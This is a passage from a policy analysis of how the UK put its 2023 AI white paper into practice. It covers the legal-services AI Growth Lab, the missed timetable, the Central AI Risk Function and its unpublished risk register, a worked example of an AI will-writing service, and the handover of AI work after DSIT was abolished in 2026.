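The version that opened in 2026 was much more modest. In June the government chose legal services as the first sector for an "advisory" Growth Lab, supported by the Information Commissioner's Office and three legal regulators: the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Legal Services Board and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. Legal requirements would stay the same, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). More than three years after the white paper, this was almost exactly the pilot DSIT had preferred, with several regulators giving advice in one sector.

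Applications opened on 3 August, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab legal services* (2026). Participants get no funding. They also get no regulatory approval or safe harbour from enforcement, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Lab*. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab* reported that the government intended to extend the scheme to other sectors later in 2026.

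A sandbox that changes the rules needs legislation. In a written parliamentary answer on 5 June 2026, a minister said that the Chancellor had announced plans to legislate for the Growth Lab and that the King's Speech had confirmed a Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (July 2026) explains that the bill would allow ministers to modify or suspend legislation for approved tests, and to make the change permanent if a test showed that the new approach was safe and effective. This goes well beyond DSIT's first pilot and would depend heavily on good evaluation, because a short test with a few willing companies may miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

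### The white paper's timetable

DSIT divided its plans into steps for the first six months, the next six months, and the period after a year. It published the white paper on 29 March 2023, so the first two deadlines fell in late September 2023 and late March 2024.

| Due | Step | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| By late September 2023 | Response to the consultation | February 2024 |
| By late September 2023 | Initial guidance for regulators | February 2024 |
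| By late September 2023 | Roadmap for setting up the functions | A short section of the February 2024 response |
| By late March 2024 | Encourage key regulators to publish guidance | Request in February 2024 for accounts of their approach by 30 April |
| By late March 2024 | Monitoring framework, for consultation | Promised again for spring 2024; publication unclear |
| By late March 2024 | Continue developing a sandbox or testbed | AI and Digital Hub opened in April 2024 |
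| After late March 2024 | First version of every function | Partly delivered |
| After late March 2024 | First evaluation report | Publication unclear |

The UK government (2023) opened a consultation with the white paper. The consultation page dates the response 6 February 2024, more than four months late. The original schedule was tight, as the consultation closed on 21 June and DSIT received 409 written responses. DSIT also used the response to cover the results of the November summit. Some later steps may have lapsed when the government changed in July 2024, a few months into the final period.

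The delay was damaging mainly because regulators were already acting on the principles in 2023, before DSIT had settled how to measure their effect. An evaluation needs a record of how regulators and companies behaved before they began using the principles, and that record becomes harder to reconstruct the longer the principles are in use.

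## The central risk function, from proposal to government team

In the white paper, DSIT proposed a central risk function to "identify, assess, prioritise and monitor" AI risks that cut across remits and might need the government to intervene. Box 3.1 lists the function's tasks, and Box 3.2 explains how officials would approach them, but neither explains how to score a risk or when a risk becomes serious enough to act on. DSIT had a team doing the work within about six months. Since then the team has worked mostly out of public view, and much of what is known about it comes from ministers' short written answers in Parliament.

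### The design

The team would begin by looking for risks. Under the plan in Box 3.2, officials would draw on industry, regulators, academics and civil society, and involve computer scientists who understand AI in depth. They would work with the horizon scanners to find new risks and keep reviewing known ones, since a minor risk can become serious when the technology improves or more people use it.

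The function would cover the whole economy and society, with large language models as a core focus, and would include "high impact but low probability" risks such as an existential threat from artificial general intelligence. Its scope grew a little after the 2023 consultation, when some respondents wanted the five principles to mention systemic risks and wider effects on society. DSIT did not change the principles but said the central risk assessment would capture such risks.

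Officials would record their findings in an AI risk register. Risk registers are a common management tool and typically list each risk with its likelihood, its severity, the person or body responsible for dealing with it (the "risk owner") and what that owner is doing. DSIT planned to encourage regulators to take the central assessments into account when choosing their measures.

The next job was to decide which risks deserved action. DSIT started from the premise that the government should tolerate some risk. That is sensible for faulty credit scores or medical software, where officials can compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. It is much harder to apply to an existential risk, which has no track record and whose probability experts dispute. DSIT grouped both kinds of risk together and did not explain how one team would weigh them against each other.

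If regulators disagreed about who should deal with a priority risk, the team would help them settle the question and, where useful, issue joint guidance. If the risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the team would identify a remedy, such as changing a regulator's remit. It would also help smaller regulators understand AI risks if they lacked technical staff. Regulators were to have a key role in designing the scheme so that it fitted their existing practices.

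Finally, the team would learn from industries that manage operational risk well. DSIT was interested in how they record failures and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). It did not name an industry, but aviation is the obvious model, because airlines and investigators learn a great deal from reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt. DSIT committed only to looking for examples of good practice and did not promise to build a reporting system for AI.

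### An AI service that writes wills

Suppose a company sells an online service that drafts a will for £20 from a customer's answers about their family and property. Writing wills is not one of the six reserved activities, so the legal services regulators would not oversee it. The gap is older than AI, since a person with no legal qualification can also write wills for money.

The software might leave out who inherits if a beneficiary dies first, or give the wrong instructions for signing and witnessing. Nobody is likely to notice until the customer has died and can no longer explain what they wanted. The risk team might hear about the problem from the horizon scanners, a legal regulator, or a charity that advises bereaved families.

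Assessing the risk would be harder than spotting it, because the complaints arrive years late. In an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament in February 2024 that the team looks at, among other things, the capabilities of models, how widely people use them, how companies release them, who is involved, and how far existing safeguards reduce the risk. For wills, officials would want to know how often the software makes a serious mistake, how many customers it has, and whether a lawyer checks the drafts. They would probably learn more from testing it on a few hundred invented families than from the complaints. They would also want to know whether competing services run on the same underlying model, since a single flaw could then spoil thousands of wills.

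The team would enter the risk in the register and rank it. The premise that some risk should be tolerated counts against a high ranking. The law already allows unqualified people to write wills, and treating software more strictly would be odd if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Cheap wills also help people who would otherwise die without one. A reasonable team might rank the risk well below AI-assisted cyberattacks and just monitor it.

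But if the tests show frequent and serious errors and the team gives the risk priority, it could bring together the regulators whose powers cover part of the risk. The Information Commissioner's Office can act if the company mishandles personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act if the company misleads customers about the quality of its wills. The two could publish joint guidance with the team's help, but neither is responsible for checking that a will does what the customer wanted.

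The team has now done nearly everything it can do alone. It could recommend a voluntary technical standard or independent testing, since DSIT accepted that not every risk needs a regulatory response. It could also recommend making will-writing a reserved activity. The legal services regulators could not take on the work on their own initiative, because it is outside their remit. The Legal Services Act 2007 sets out the six reserved activities, so ministers would have to take up the recommendation and Parliament would have to agree. The company could keep selling wills in the meantime.

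Legal services policy belongs to the Ministry of Justice, so DSIT's team would also have had to persuade another department to act. That department might reasonably ask why it should regulate wills written by software but not those written by unqualified people. A central team can find a gap that AI exposes, but closing it may mean reopening an old question that has little to do with AI.

### CAIRF and the AI Safety Institute

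DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) in autumn 2023, according to an answer that the minister Feryal Clark gave a year later, republished by Parallel Parliament. She described a group of policymakers and AI experts who continuously identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government policy paper from November 2023, describes CAIRF as "recently established".

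The Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, initially planned to test whether advanced models could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, what harm they might do to society, how well their safeguards hold up, and whether people could lose control of them. It was to pass its findings to CAIRF and other parts of government. DSIT later said the Institute would provide "foundational insights" for the central risk assessment.

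The two bodies therefore did different work on the same risks. If the Institute found that a new model could guide a novice through part of the process of making a pathogen, CAIRF would have to work out what this meant for the country, including who could use the model, whether controls on laboratory supplies would stop them, and which department should respond. Neither body is a regulator, and the Institute does not certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them.

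This arrangement gives CAIRF better evidence on some risks than on others. The Institute concentrates on the most advanced models, but many of the white paper's concerns involved more ordinary software, such as tools that shortlist job applicants or price insurance. CAIRF would have to rely largely on regulators and departments for evidence about those tools, and some of these bodies had little AI expertise. The Institute also seems to have received far more public attention than CAIRF, and probably more resources. It had over 100 technical specialists by October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The government does not appear to have published a figure for CAIRF.

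In February 2024, DSIT reported that it had recruited a multidisciplinary team with expertise in risk, regulation and AI. Its members had backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law, close to the mix proposed in Box 3.2. The department was also considering whether to write a risk management framework like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's, which organisations can use voluntarily to manage the risks of their own AI systems.

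Ministers told Parliament roughly who would act on the team's findings. Bhatti said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that CAIRF would identify a risk owner somewhere in government, and that DSIT itself would be responsible for "cross-cutting mitigations". When an MP asked whether DSIT had set itself a deadline for acting once a risk entered the register, Bhatti did not give one. He replied, also on Parallel Parliament, that the right plan depends on the risk and that in many cases another department is in the lead.

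He had a point, because the same deadline could hardly suit both deepfake fraud and the loss of control over an advanced model. But DSIT could have set a deadline for naming an owner, or for the owner to produce a plan. If it did, it did not tell Parliament. Without such a deadline, a risk can stay in the register for years while each department waits for another to act.

### The unpublished register

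In the white paper, DSIT promised to publish a draft register for consultation no earlier than late March 2024, 12 months after the white paper came out. Officials already had a working version in 2023. In its February 2024 response, DSIT said the register would be "a single source of truth" for regulators, government departments and external groups, and promised a "targeted" consultation starting that spring. This was a weaker commitment than publishing a draft, because officials can run a targeted consultation by showing a draft to selected people.

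Shortly afterwards the department seemed to restore the stronger commitment. When an MP asked how many risks the team had identified and how many were in the register, DSIT gave neither number, but said that it had committed to publishing the register and that this "will commence from Spring 2024", according to Parallel Parliament. It is not clear whether the targeted consultation took place. The Conservatives lost the general election in July.

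The new Labour government kept the register but did not renew the promise to publish it. In December 2024, when the register had existed for about a year, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government intended to introduce it. Lord Vallance, formerly Sir Patrick and by then a minister, confirmed that it existed and said the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on its understanding of AI risks, according to the text on Parallel Parliament. He did not mention a consultation or give a publication date.

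Searches found no published version of the register, draft or final, and no copy released under the Freedom of Information Act. One may exist, and officials may have shown drafts to regulators or companies in private. The register was still in use in February 2026, when the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said it covered "the full spectrum of AI risks" that could affect the UK. He said its subjects included national security, defence, the economy and society.

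The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a document secret. An entry that explains how an AI system could help someone attack a power station, and which safeguards are missing, would be useful to an attacker. But the government already publishes a National Risk Register, a public version of its confidential assessment of the most serious emergencies the country might face. It could have done the same for AI by leaving out the sensitive entries, and many of the risks that concerned DSIT in 2023, such as unfair recruitment software, are hardly sensitive.

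When asked to add scenarios in which people lose control of AI to the next National Risk Register, Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a medium- or long-term challenge, and that the government had analysed it in a separate publication on chronic risks. The public can therefore read the government's general view of AI as a long-term problem, but cannot see which individual risks officials rank highest, who is responsible for them, or whether anything has changed since 2023.

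The secrecy makes the register less useful for its original purpose, because external groups cannot use it as a source of truth without seeing it. Researchers cannot point out a missing risk or challenge a ranking, and a company cannot check whether the government considers its product a concern. Regulators may well have access, but no public answer describes how they use it.

### The toolkit and the end of DSIT

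When the government announced DSIT's abolition on 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office took over the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Online safety, misinformation and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while science and innovation went to a renamed business department. The Prime Minister also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to lead overall strategy.

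The official fact sheet does not name CAIRF, and the government does not appear to have said anywhere else where the team now sits. The Cabinet Office is the most likely location, since CAIRF's work was closest to AI strategy and drew on the Institute's research. If the team did move there, it joined the department that answers to Parliament for the National Risk Register, which might make it easier to produce a public version of the AI register. The government may instead have merged the team into another unit or closed it.

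The uncertainty matters in practice because DSIT, which no longer exists, was responsible for mitigations that cut across departments. Some of the risks involved have a fairly obvious new owner. AI-generated misinformation, for example, presumably belongs to the culture department. Others could now fall between DSIT's three successors, the sort of gap CAIRF was set up to find.

The most recent official guidance that mentions the team leaves its location unclear. On 8 September 2026, nearly seven weeks after the announcement, the UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. The toolkit encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service and CAIRF, which it still places in DSIT but lists under the wrong name, "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team". The same request and mistake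 appear in the UK government's *Purpose of the Toolkit*, an undated web version that seems to be older. Officials probably copied the wording without checking it, so it is weak evidence that the team still exists.

The toolkit gives a rare description of what CAIRF's staff were doing. They were preparing common risk scenarios and mapping the causes of each, so that departments could treat the cause of a problem. If a government chatbot gives people wrong advice about benefits, the cause might be an out-of-date document, a model that invents answers, or staff who have stopped checking its replies, and each needs a different remedy. The shared logs would help CAIRF choose which risks to map first. This is useful work that one team can do once for all departments.

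The logs would be less useful for ranking national risks. The toolkit has project teams score a risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then multiply the two. A catastrophic event with a probability below 5% scores 5, the same as a negligible one that is almost certain. The top impact category in the UK government's web version begins at a loss of £1 million or an outage of more than a day. That threshold may suit a single project, but a national register has to distinguish a £1 million loss from an AI-assisted pandemic. Teams may weight the scores. Nothing suggests that CAIRF used this method for its own register, and its actual method is not public.

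In his October 2026 statement, Narayan announced new plans for responding to serious incidents caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The government is developing the plans with the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department. He said the AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, was leading the wider programme. He did not mention CAIRF or the register. Ministers often leave small teams out of such statements, so the omission proves little, but Clark had described preparing for AI risks as CAIRF's mission two years earlier.

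The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, also says that the government will look at how to identify and report near misses. Three and a half years after Box 3.2, the government was still considering options. The proposals are also narrower than what DSIT had in mind, because they are tied to a cyber security bill that protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. A company whose software nearly ruined a few thousand wills would probably not have to report it.
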